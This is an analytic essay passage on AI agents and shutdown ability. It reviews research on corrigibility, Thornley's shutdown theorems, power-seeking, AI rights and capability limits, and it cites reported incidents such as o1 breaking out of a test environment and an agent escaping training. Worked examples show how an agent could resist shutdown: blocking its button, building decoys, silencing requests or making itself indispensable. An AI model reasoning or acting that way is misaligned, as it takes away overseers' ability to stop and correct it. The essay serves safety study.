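Speed also brings risk. High-frequency trading firms must act too quickly to involve many people in their decisions, which Branwen thinks helps explain the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital. When something goes wrong at such a firm, losses can mount before anyone understands the problem. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

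### Whether choosing actions makes a system more intelligent

Branwen considers the technical argument more important. A system that can decide what to examine, how long to compute and which examples to learn from can do better with less data.

Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the material is solid or liquid at one temperature. If the temperatures are random, the system needs on the order of a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree. If it chooses the temperatures, it can start at 500 degrees, discard the half of the range that cannot contain the melting point, and repeat with the other half. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range into 1,024 parts.

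Other choices take place inside the network, such as concentrating on the relevant part of a sentence or spending longer on a hard problem. Some systems also act in an environment and learn from the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human Go games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that those records did not contain.

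Branwen adds a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also assumes that a better score means better service, which is not always true. The bank forecaster described earlier, for example, improved its score by causing a bank run.

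Most of Branwen's examples involve much less agency than the kind Bengio and others fear. The melting-point system chooses tests for the information they will provide, and needs no preference about how the world turns out. Scientist AI allows such choices. If a task needs more agency than that, Bengio and colleagues would put it in the scaffold's code, which people can read and audit, and have the Predictor check the results.

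The Scientist AI design gives up some ability, because some skills are very hard to learn without acting. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of random movements contains almost no successes to learn from. The arm has to repeat its best attempt so far and adjust its movements based on the result. Consequence-invariant training rules this out, because it forbids rewarding a system for its effects in the world. Nobody knows how much ability would be lost, since LawZero has not published results from a trained Scientist AI.

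Some of the most striking recent results are in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI runs that produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's systems also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form a computer can check. People asking a chatbot one question at a time could hardly have worked on that scale. Genewein and colleagues describe large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organisations of people.

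The mathematical results are strong evidence that large-scale search is useful, but weaker evidence that the system doing the search needs goals of its own. In principle, a human-readable scaffold could ask a non-agentic predictor which steps look promising, check them by computer and keep those that work, though nobody has shown that this would do as well.

### If only one company abstains

A company that refused to build agents would leave that market to its many rivals. In April 2025, François, Péran and colleagues judged in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that open models, which others can run and modify, already performed nearly as well as the leading closed ones. The company's own predictor might also help its rivals, since anyone able to query it freely could build an agent by putting it in a scaffold.

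*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if strong tools improve while agents lag behind, the first influential agents will immediately be able to use the planning ability that has built up in those tools. It therefore suggests that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. This makes sense only if agents are inevitable and delaying them would not lead to better safeguards. The argument is also less relevant now that companies routinely turn their best models into agents.

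*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. But it argues that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One example it gives is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If this is right, a company that wants to avoid agency has to change how it trains its models as well as leave out the scaffold. But OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the example doesn't show that a predictor trained without such rewards would also become more driven.

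A rule against selling highly autonomous agents, if it bound every company, would protect a cautious company from losing customers to a less cautious one. It would not stop a hobbyist from using a scaffold to build an agent, but it could be much less intrusive than a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence from being built. It argued that because the cost of building it was falling and the number of builders was rising, a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime.

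Such races have ended before. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists several industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. They could do so because other people bore much of the cost of accidents, and the races ended when regulation made the companies bear it. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But a self-driving car is an agent, so the example is better evidence for making companies build agents carefully than for doing without them.

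It is also usually clear when a car has caused a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the harms of social media are much harder to trace, and that its regulators have been slow. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although the pressure may be greatest there. Branwen describes a shortage of American drone pilots and signs that operational demands were turning human control into a formality.

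### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They say competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want a shared limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

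*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that companies must follow the same rules so that cautious ones are not left behind. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a leading developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage for safety, at least briefly.

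The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment under the same title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Agreement may also be hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry was discussing, and predicts that OpenAI will soon learn how difficult it is to get every leading developer to agree.

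The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the average log loss, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Perplexity does not directly measure agency, so a limit based on it could restrict a very accurate predictor with no goals while allowing a less accurate model to run unsupervised with powerful tools.

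The limit might even encourage agency. A company whose model had reached it could still make the model more useful through reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of text prediction. According to Bengio, this kind of training can give models goals that nobody intended.

### Limiting what agents may do

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety efforts should limit an AI system's power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than its capability or agency. On their account, people lose control in two steps: a capable system first gains great power, then uses it against human interests. Most work on alignment tries to prevent the second step. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first by restricting what systems are permitted to do.

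They agree with Branwen that requiring a person to approve every action is a poor way to do this. The person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. But there are many options between full supervision and none. The principle of least privilege, borrowed from computer security, gives each system only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. For example, an agent asked to repair a program could edit a copy and run the tests freely, but could not alter the live version or read customers' data.

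In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and Narayanan add that nothing in the technology makes full automation inevitable. They want more research on systems that increase what people and teams can do, and attribute the present emphasis on automation partly to commercial incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. Partly autonomous systems of this kind could keep much of the economic benefit of agents, because people would review only a few consequential steps.

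The incidents of July 2026 were a hard test of this approach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking.

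That admission matters because their approach depends on companies restricting their agents. The commercial pressure that weakens human review also discourages narrow permissions, since an agent with wider access can finish more jobs. Withholding goals would provide some protection when permissions prove too broad. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which leaves time to improve the controls.

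Yann LeCun would keep goals and build limits into the agent itself. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of each possible sequence of actions. A separate cost module scores the predicted results, and the system carries out the sequence with the lowest score. The designers fix part of that module, and training cannot change that part. LeCun has since called this approach "objective-driven AI", in which some objectives act as guardrails.

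Much depends on whether designers write an agent's limits as penalties or as strict rules. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a room in 20 seconds by brushing past a child or in 30 seconds by going round. It chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the time in seconds plus a penalty of 5 for touching anyone. The short route scores 25 and the long one 30, so the robot brushes past the child. With a penalty of 15 it goes round, but it would still touch someone to avoid a detour that takes more than 15 extra seconds. A strict rule against any plan that involves touching a person prevents this however long the detour is.

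In LeCun's design, people would write the basic objectives themselves, which answers the worry that training produces goals nobody specified, but they might write the wrong ones. The robot would also obey its rule only as well as its learned model could recognise a child and predict where the child would move. A limit such as "do not manipulate anyone" is much harder to write as an objective, and a capable planner would search for actions that the wording failed to exclude. Bengio's guardrail has the same difficulty when it checks an agent's proposals. Both designs therefore need a good description of harm, and they differ mainly over whether the most intelligent part of the system should pursue goals at all.

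## What shutdown ability is, and the case for keeping it

Shutdown ability means that people have the means to stop a system and that the system does not defeat those means. People may still need to stop an agent that has guardrails or built-in rules, because these cover only the harms that their designers managed to describe.

People can shut down most software as long as they have the means to do so. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and can't prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on what they want. A more powerful agent might disable its off switch, copy itself to another server, block access to its power supply, or make promises and threats, so whether it stops would also depend on what the agent wants.

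An agent can also obey a shutdown request while other agents it created keep running. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which counts as complete only when those other agents have stopped too. Their main example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window.

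### Corrigible and shutdownable agents

Soares and colleagues define corrigibility broadly. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least tells them. It also preserves their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

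Thornley uses a narrower standard, calling an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. He makes this precise by imagining a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses essentially the same three conditions.

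In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down. An agent must comply with such requests and not try to prevent them, but only in stated circumstances, because different situations may call for different behaviour. He also drops the ban on the agent causing such requests.

| Requirement | Four conditions of Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Thorstad |
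|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on request | Yes | Yes | In stated circumstances |
| Does not prevent the request | Yes | Yes | In stated circumstances |
| Does not cause the request | No | Yes | No |
| Repairs or reports a broken switch | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps the agents it creates correctable | Yes | No | No |
| Otherwise works competently | No | Yes | Yes |

When Soares and colleagues turn from corrigibility in general to an agent with a shutdown button, they add the ban on causing a shutdown request and a version of the competence requirement. Without the competence requirement, a machine that never did anything would meet the other requirements. Thornley also includes it because, if the only agents people can reliably stop are useless, developers may build useful agents that people can't stop.

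Thornley proves theorems suggesting that his three conditions are hard to meet together, while Thorstad doubts that such results show much about catastrophic risk. The definitions also differ in what they require of an agent, as one case shows.

### An agent that warns its operators

Suppose an agent controls the chemicals added to a town's drinking water. It works out that the formula it has to follow will produce a poisonous dose at midnight, and it isn't allowed to change the formula or skip a dose. It tells the operators and recommends that they shut it down before midnight.

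The warning passes all four of Soares and colleagues' conditions because it is honest and helps the operators intervene. An agent that hid the problem to keep running would fail. For shutdown buttons, they also require that an agent's goals give it no reason to get the button pressed. The warning meets this requirement if the agent is only reporting a problem, but not if the agent gains from the shutdown.

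Thornley's definition may not allow an agent to recommend a shutdown, because an agent that urges people to press the button seems to be trying to cause the press. In his formal model, however, the action called "Cause" challenges human control over the button, while an accurate warning arguably leaves the operators in control. A cautious reader might let the agent describe the danger but not recommend a shutdown.

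Thorstad does not assume that it is bad for agents to encourage shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. But he examines only cases in which an agent's actions would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Poisoning one town would not qualify, so his definition would not require an agent doing that to stop when its operators asked. Using the definition for everyday safety would require widening the circumstances it covers.

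Carey and Everitt come closest to requiring the warning. Their standard, "shutdown instructability", has a condition called vigilance, under which the agent must ensure that people request shutdown whenever, on the information they have, stopping looks better than continuing. A clear warning is one of the simplest ways to do that.

The ban on causing shutdown exists because an agent with shutdown as a goal could be dangerous. Soares and colleagues note that if such an agent could not press its own button, it might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses making shutdown an AI system's primary goal, so that a system capable of escaping human control would switch itself off instead. The proposal has to rule out extreme ways of achieving shutdown, such as blowing up the world.

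An agent that says "stop me or the water will be poisoned" is warning its operators if the danger exists anyway, and threatening them if it created the danger to get itself stopped. A sensible rule would allow agents to report dangers but not to create or exaggerate them, though operators with a few hours to decide might struggle to tell a warning from a threat.

### Why people should keep the ability

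The first reason to keep the ability to shut down an AI agent is that the goals its training has produced are hard to check before anyone uses it. Testing helps, but a system can pass a test in a way its designers never imagined.

Some errors appear only when people use a system somewhere new. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the solutions used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It produced the right output in the laboratory but would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

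The same difficulty affects tests of shutdown itself. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, asked whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a similar one. They proved that, for two broad classes of agents, a small change in the setting has only a limited effect. But they also found an exception, which they call "playing dead". If the new setting contains a state that looks almost exactly like being off but that the agent can leave, even a tiny change can turn an agent that always shut down into one that never does.

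People may also change their minds. Thornley observes that even if developers succeed in building agents that serve what people want now, people might want something else later. A shutdown button would let them retire those agents and build new ones.

These arguments favour a switch only because stopping an agent is usually much easier to undo than letting it continue. An operator who stops a coding agent by mistake can restart it from its saved record and lose perhaps an hour, but nobody can recall private files that an agent has published. Gunter and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't resist shutdown would probably do only limited damage, because people would stop it as soon as they noticed the problem. Their argument holds for harm people can see while it is happening, but not for damage done as fast as Wiener feared.

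### What an imperfect switch is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how reliable a switch has to be. A system is worth 50 if it works properly, but it has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that will cause a loss of 1,000. The switch stops 90 per cent of flawed runs before they do damage, but it also wrongly stops 5 per cent of good runs. A stopped run is worth nothing.

| Outcome | Value | Probability without a switch | Probability with a switch |
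|---|---|---|---|
| Good run finishes | 50 | 0.98 | 0.931 |
| Good run wrongly stopped | 0 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Flawed run stopped in time | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Flawed run does its damage | −1,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| **Expected value** | | **29** | **44.55** |

Wrongly stopped runs cause an average loss of 2.45 (0.98 × 0.05 × 50). The flaw causes an average loss of 20 if nobody can stop it (0.02 × 1,000), so a switch that works a fraction *p* of the time prevents a loss of 20*p*. The switch is worth having if 20*p* is more than 2.45, so it needs to work only about 12 per cent of the time.

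The threshold is low because the flaw would do so much damage. If the damage were 100 instead of 1,000, the switch would save 1.8 and lose 2.45, and people would do better without it. The argument for shutdown ability is therefore much stronger for systems that could do serious damage than for a program that sorts photographs.

The 90 per cent combines both parts of shutdown ability. If people notice 95 per cent of flawed runs in time and stop 95 per cent of those, they stop about 90 per cent of all flawed runs. The figure has to hold for flawed systems in particular, because the flaw that makes a system dangerous might also make it resist shutdown. A switch might therefore work in every test on well-behaved systems but fail on flawed ones. If it stopped only one flawed run in ten, it would fall below the threshold, however well it had performed in tests.

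### When stopping does harm

A sudden stop can itself be dangerous. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent putting up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first has to take down everything it has started, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. They conclude that it is hard even to define what "shut down" should mean for such an agent.

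This is a reason to design safe stops, much as a lift needs brakes as well as a power switch. In the numerical example, suppose that every stop, right or wrong, also does damage worth 100. The switch stops 6.7 per cent of runs, so the expected value falls by 6.7 to 37.85, still well above the 29 expected without a switch. People would do better with no switch only if each stop did damage worth more than about 232, which is over four times the value of a good run.

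However, an agent could exploit the objection by making itself indispensable. If a hospital depended on an agent so heavily that patients would die without it, the operators would have good reason never to turn it off, even if it was behaving badly. To prevent this, Carey and Everitt add a condition they call caution, which requires that people can always shut the agent down without ending up worse off than some acceptable baseline. Meeting that condition also requires work from people, such as keeping staff who can take over. A long shutdown procedure also needs a time limit, or a flawed agent could use it as an excuse to keep running.

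### When people misjudge

People in charge of a switch will sometimes stop a system that is working well. They may panic, or they may not understand an unusual but correct plan. In the example, they could wrongly stop as many as 36 per cent of good runs and still gain more than they lose, because each mistake loses 50 and each disaster loses 1,000.

Failing to shut down a system that should be stopped is a more serious mistake than stopping one needlessly. People may trust a system that has worked well for months and ignore signs that something has gone wrong, or they may see the signs too late. This makes the switch less useful, but it is a reason to improve monitoring and to build an agent that gives its operators accurate information, rather than to remove the switch.

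If agents may refuse any shutdown request they judge to be mistaken, a flawed agent is likely to misjudge requests and refuse in exactly the cases for which people want a switch. An agent with sound judgement would avoid some harmful interruptions. A better use of the agent's judgement, Thorstad suggests, is to treat a request to stop as evidence that something may be badly wrong, which should make a competent agent more cautious about continuing.

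People can also stop a system in bad faith, for instance to shut down a service that a rival depends on. Rules about who may use the switch can reduce that risk without letting the agent decide whether it is stopped.

### When a system already has good values

A system that reliably did the right thing would stop by itself whenever stopping was best. Carey and Everitt call this property shutdown alignment. It has an advantage over obedience because nobody has to watch the system constantly, but a system can have it even when people have no control at all. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, yet it still shuts down in the right cases because it has correctly worked out what the user really values.

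The user of that chatbot gets a good result only while the chatbot is right. If it misunderstands the user, nothing the user says will correct it. An outside observer also can't tell whether a system is ignoring instructions because it knows better or because it is flawed.

With the other numbers unchanged, keeping the switch is better whenever the chance of the flaw is above about 0.28 per cent, or one in 360. People would therefore need to be more than 99.7 per cent sure that the system had no such flaw before removing the switch became the better choice. A system with good values would also lose little by accepting a switch, since people would seldom have reason to use it.

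### When a system may have interests of its own

If an AI system can suffer, or has interests that matter for their own sake, shutting it down might wrong it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any AI system has such interests or ever could.

Landymore reports in *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* that Bengio warned in December 2025 against giving AI systems rights. Bengio feared that systems with rights might turn on people before anyone could shut them down.

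Earlier that year, Bengio and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino had raised a legal problem in the journal *Science*. If a class of AI systems had a right to survival, people might have little legal room to shut it down when safety required it. They compared this to nuclear disarmament, which is already complicated even though nobody argues that the bombs have a right to exist. They proposed building AI systems that seem and function more like tools.

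*On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a philosophical commentary on the *Science* article, agrees with that remedy, partly because many possible signs of consciousness are tied to agency. But it points out that refusing AI systems all protection also has risks. A misaligned system might be less willing to cooperate with people who gave it none, and people could be severely mistreating any future systems that are conscious. The commentary proposes proportionate safeguards. For example, people may restrict the freedom of someone with a dangerous infection, but they may not kill that person when a milder measure would work. For AI, this principle would favour pausing a system over deleting it and would seldom rule out a pause.

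In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend some rights for AI systems without assuming that these systems have feelings. Their argument concerns future systems that are misaligned, able to plan strategically and powerful enough to threaten people. Because the law treats such a system as property, its owner can switch it off at will, which gives the system a reason to strike first.

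They model this as a prisoner's dilemma between people and AI systems, in which "attacking" includes shutting a system down or retraining it. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking, so both attack, even though both would be better off if neither did.

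Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare right not to be shut down would not reliably keep an AI system from fighting people. In their model, a system that obeys people who exploit it gets nothing without the right and might get 1,500 with it. Obeying would then be better than fighting, which gets the system 1,000. But if the right were worth only 900 to the system, it would fight. The system would also have to believe that people would keep respecting the right as AI became more capable, and people have no credible way to promise that.

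Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Each trade leaves both sides better off, so the gains add up. If long-term trade raised the value of peace to, say, 6,000 for each side, attacking a peaceful partner for 5,000 would no longer be the better choice. Both sides might still attack, because a side that expected an attack would do better to fight. Each would therefore need some assurance that the other would stay peaceful. The rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth and buy weapons or influence, so Salib and Goldstein would grant them on the condition that AI systems not use their resources to become more able to harm people. They accept that trade would not restrain a system powerful enough to defeat people with almost no loss to itself.

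This is a serious argument about what to do if uncontrollable agents already exist, but a weaker reason to give up shutdown ability before they do. In the model, conflict arises because the AI systems have goals of their own that shutdown would frustrate. Agents that accepted shutdown would not have this reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein themselves say it might be wise to forbid dangerous systems until alignment improves, if that were feasible.

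Anthropic has tried a more limited response, which keeps the power to shut models down but makes shutdown less final. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights, the numerical settings that make up a model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it and record any preferences it has about future models, but the company does not promise to act on them. Anthropic describes the model's welfare as its most speculative reason for these commitments. It also cites safety, because some Claude models misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

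In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users attached to particular models. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Its retirement was unusually mild, since paying users can still use the model and it has a weekly newsletter of essays, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports.

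Preserving a model's weights fits well with the case for shutdown ability because it makes a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse. But it could be unsafe if the model were extremely dangerous. *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping such a model might be reckless, because an outsider could steal the weights or an AI system could copy them out. It concludes that Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise to preserve weights. A reply in the same discussion suggests storing dangerous models offline and in isolation, as laboratories store smallpox. That would protect against theft over a network, but not against theft by someone with access to the store.

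## Why a capable agent might resist being stopped

Preserving a model makes a shutdown easier to reverse, but a capable agent may have a reason to prevent the shutdown. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if people leave it running and 1 if they stop it. It expects a 50 per cent chance that they will press its shutdown button, and it can block the button by giving up 2 units of reward. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 2 = 8 if it blocks it, so an agent that chooses the option with the higher expected reward will block the button.

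An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without wanting to survive. Suppose it receives a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 1 if it is stopped, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the off button. Disabling the button would raise its expected reward by 4.5, so it will do this if it has to give up less than 4.5 in the process. If the two rewards were swapped, it would have the same reason to make sure the button was pressed. If interfering with the button meant giving up 2, the agent would leave it alone only if the two rewards differed by less than 4.

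These numbers have to reflect everything the agent values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent that disliked defying people might value blocking the button at much less than 8. The theorists therefore have to show that useful agents will usually prefer one outcome to the other strongly enough to act on it.

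### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley gives an agent three choices: leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. At first he assumes that tampering is free and changes only the probability that the button is pressed. He then sets six conditions:

- The agent ranks two options the same way whatever else is on offer.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
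- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a better chance of getting that outcome.
- Shifting probability between outcomes it considers equally good makes no difference to it.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges its actions by where it expects them to lead.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

Thornley proved that an agent meeting these conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and will reliably try to cause it to be pressed if it prefers to stop. This is because tampering makes the preferred outcome more likely and, under the last condition, has no other effect the agent cares about. None of the conditions requires the agent to maximise expected utility, so the theorem can still apply even if Bales is right that capable systems need not do so.

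An agent with no preference between running and stopping would have no reason to resist being stopped. Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it considers a short run with 3 facts exactly as good as a long run with 3, it must consider that short run worse than a long run with 4. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, so at most 6 pairs are ties, and the agent prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

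An agent that aims to find facts could prefer a short run to a long one, for instance if the short run yields 5 facts and the long run yields none. But stopping early does not help it find more facts, so in the choices it actually faces, it would mostly prefer to keep running.

This theorem also assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, so that if it prefers neither, it considers them equal. People often don't meet this condition. Someone torn between two careers will usually stay torn even if the pay in one of them improves slightly. Thornley has since explored training agents with gaps of this kind in their preferences.

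In practice, tampering takes time and computing power that the agent could have spent on its task. Thornley's third theorem suggests that this won't reliably deter an agent from tampering with the button, because useful agents must be patient. In his example, a good fact-finder should be willing to give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. Under his conditions, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101, and a more patient agent will give up more.

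The button example shows why making an agent impatient is a poor way to keep it from resisting shutdown. Suppose the agent loses 2 now by blocking the button and gains 4.5 ten steps later. If it values each step at 95 per cent of the one before, the gain is worth about 2.7 now, so it blocks the button. At 90 per cent, the gain is worth about 1.6, so it leaves the button alone. But the less patient agent would also refuse to spend 2 on equipment that would bring in 4.5 ten steps later.

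Developers could instead train the agent to dislike tampering, which would break the last of the six conditions. Thornley doubts they could be confident of the result. An agent punished for blocking a button may learn to avoid only that method, and still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The dislike may also be too weak. If it lowers the value of tampering by 3 in the original example, blocking the button is worth 5 instead of 8, which is less than the 5.5 for leaving it alone. But if the agent then finds an opportunity worth 20, blocking is worth 15 and leaving the button alone is worth 10.5, so the agent again prefers to block it.

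### When people ask the agent to stop

In Thornley's setting, nobody has yet asked the agent to stop. Thorstad adds a step in which a person asks it to stop before it chooses. People usually have a reason for asking, so a competent agent should treat the request as evidence that continuing may do serious harm.

Suppose the agent learns from the request that there is a 30 per cent chance that continuing will lead to a loss of 30 instead of a gain of 10. Preventing the shutdown is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 − 2 = −4, while stopping is still worth 1, so the agent stops. In this example, it would stop whenever the request led it to put the chance of the loss above 17.5 per cent.

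The calculation depends on whether the agent counts the harm. If the harm affects people but not the agent's goal, an agent that cares only about that goal still gets its 10.

| How much of the harm the agent counts | Value of preventing the shutdown | Value of stopping | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | −4 | 1 | Stops |
| Half of it | 2 | 1 | Resists |
| None of it | 8 | 1 | Resists |

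The harm turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 30, a drop of 40. An agent that counts half of that drop expects to lose 0.3 × 20 = 6, which leaves it with 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. It therefore resists, even though it understands the warning and cares about people to some extent.

Thorstad acknowledges that his reply would fail for agents that were badly confused about morality and human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. But he thinks anyone who expects such agents needs a separate argument for it. He notes that his dog does not always do what he wants but will not eat him, and he thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys may likewise be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

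The dog also shows how a request can change a preference without giving any information about harm. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but when Thorstad tells it to drop the food, it would rather obey. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to comply. Such an agent cares whether it has tampered with the button after a request, so it fails the last of Thornley's conditions.

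However, an agent that merely dislikes defying requests can prevent people from making them. Similarly, a dog that always drops things on command may learn to eat them out of sight. If acting in advance to keep people from asking lowers the agent's score by 2, it ends up with 8 without disobeying anyone, compared with 5.5 if it lets them decide.

An agent that counts the harm has a reason not to silence people, because a request to stop would give it useful information. Suppose people will ask it to stop half the time, and only when there is a 30 per cent chance of the loss. If the agent silences them, it gets 10 in half the cases and an average of −2 in the other half. That averages 4, or 2 after subtracting the 2 it loses by silencing them. If it lets them speak, it averages 5.5. An agent that counts the harm therefore has a reason to keep the button working both before and after a request,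 whereas an agent that is only obedient may have one only afterwards.

### What training leaves open

If an agent's response to a request depends on what it cares about, the question in dispute is what training makes it care about. Thornley's theorems do not address this question because they start with an agent that already has preferences. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers all the goals an agent might have learned, given how it behaved in training.

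Researchers trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted two goals equally well: reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a situation entirely unlike its training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to places it can visit repeatedly. Suppose its goal assigns a value of 5 to being shut down, which can happen only once, and 1 to each visit to a certain room. If all its future visits to the room are together worth three times as much as a single visit, they total 3, so the agent chooses shutdown.

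Swapping the two values makes shutdown worth 1 and the room worth 15, so the agent stays on. Training never included either state, so the new goal fits the agent's past behaviour as well as the old one. If there are *n* such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* counterparts that favour staying on. The share of goals that avoid shutdown is therefore at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90 per cent for nine rooms.

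The proof uses a theorem from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which extended earlier results about agents that choose perfectly to many other ways of making decisions. The theorem applies when changing the agent's goal can easily redirect its choice, as the swap does here.

Krakovna and Kramar convert a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with it. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If one goal favoured accepting shutdown and nine favoured avoiding it, but training was 81 times as likely to produce the first as each of the others, the agent would accept shutdown 90 per cent of the time. They list this assumption among their simplifications, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, cares a great deal about the future, and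 cannot return from the new situation to anything it met in training.

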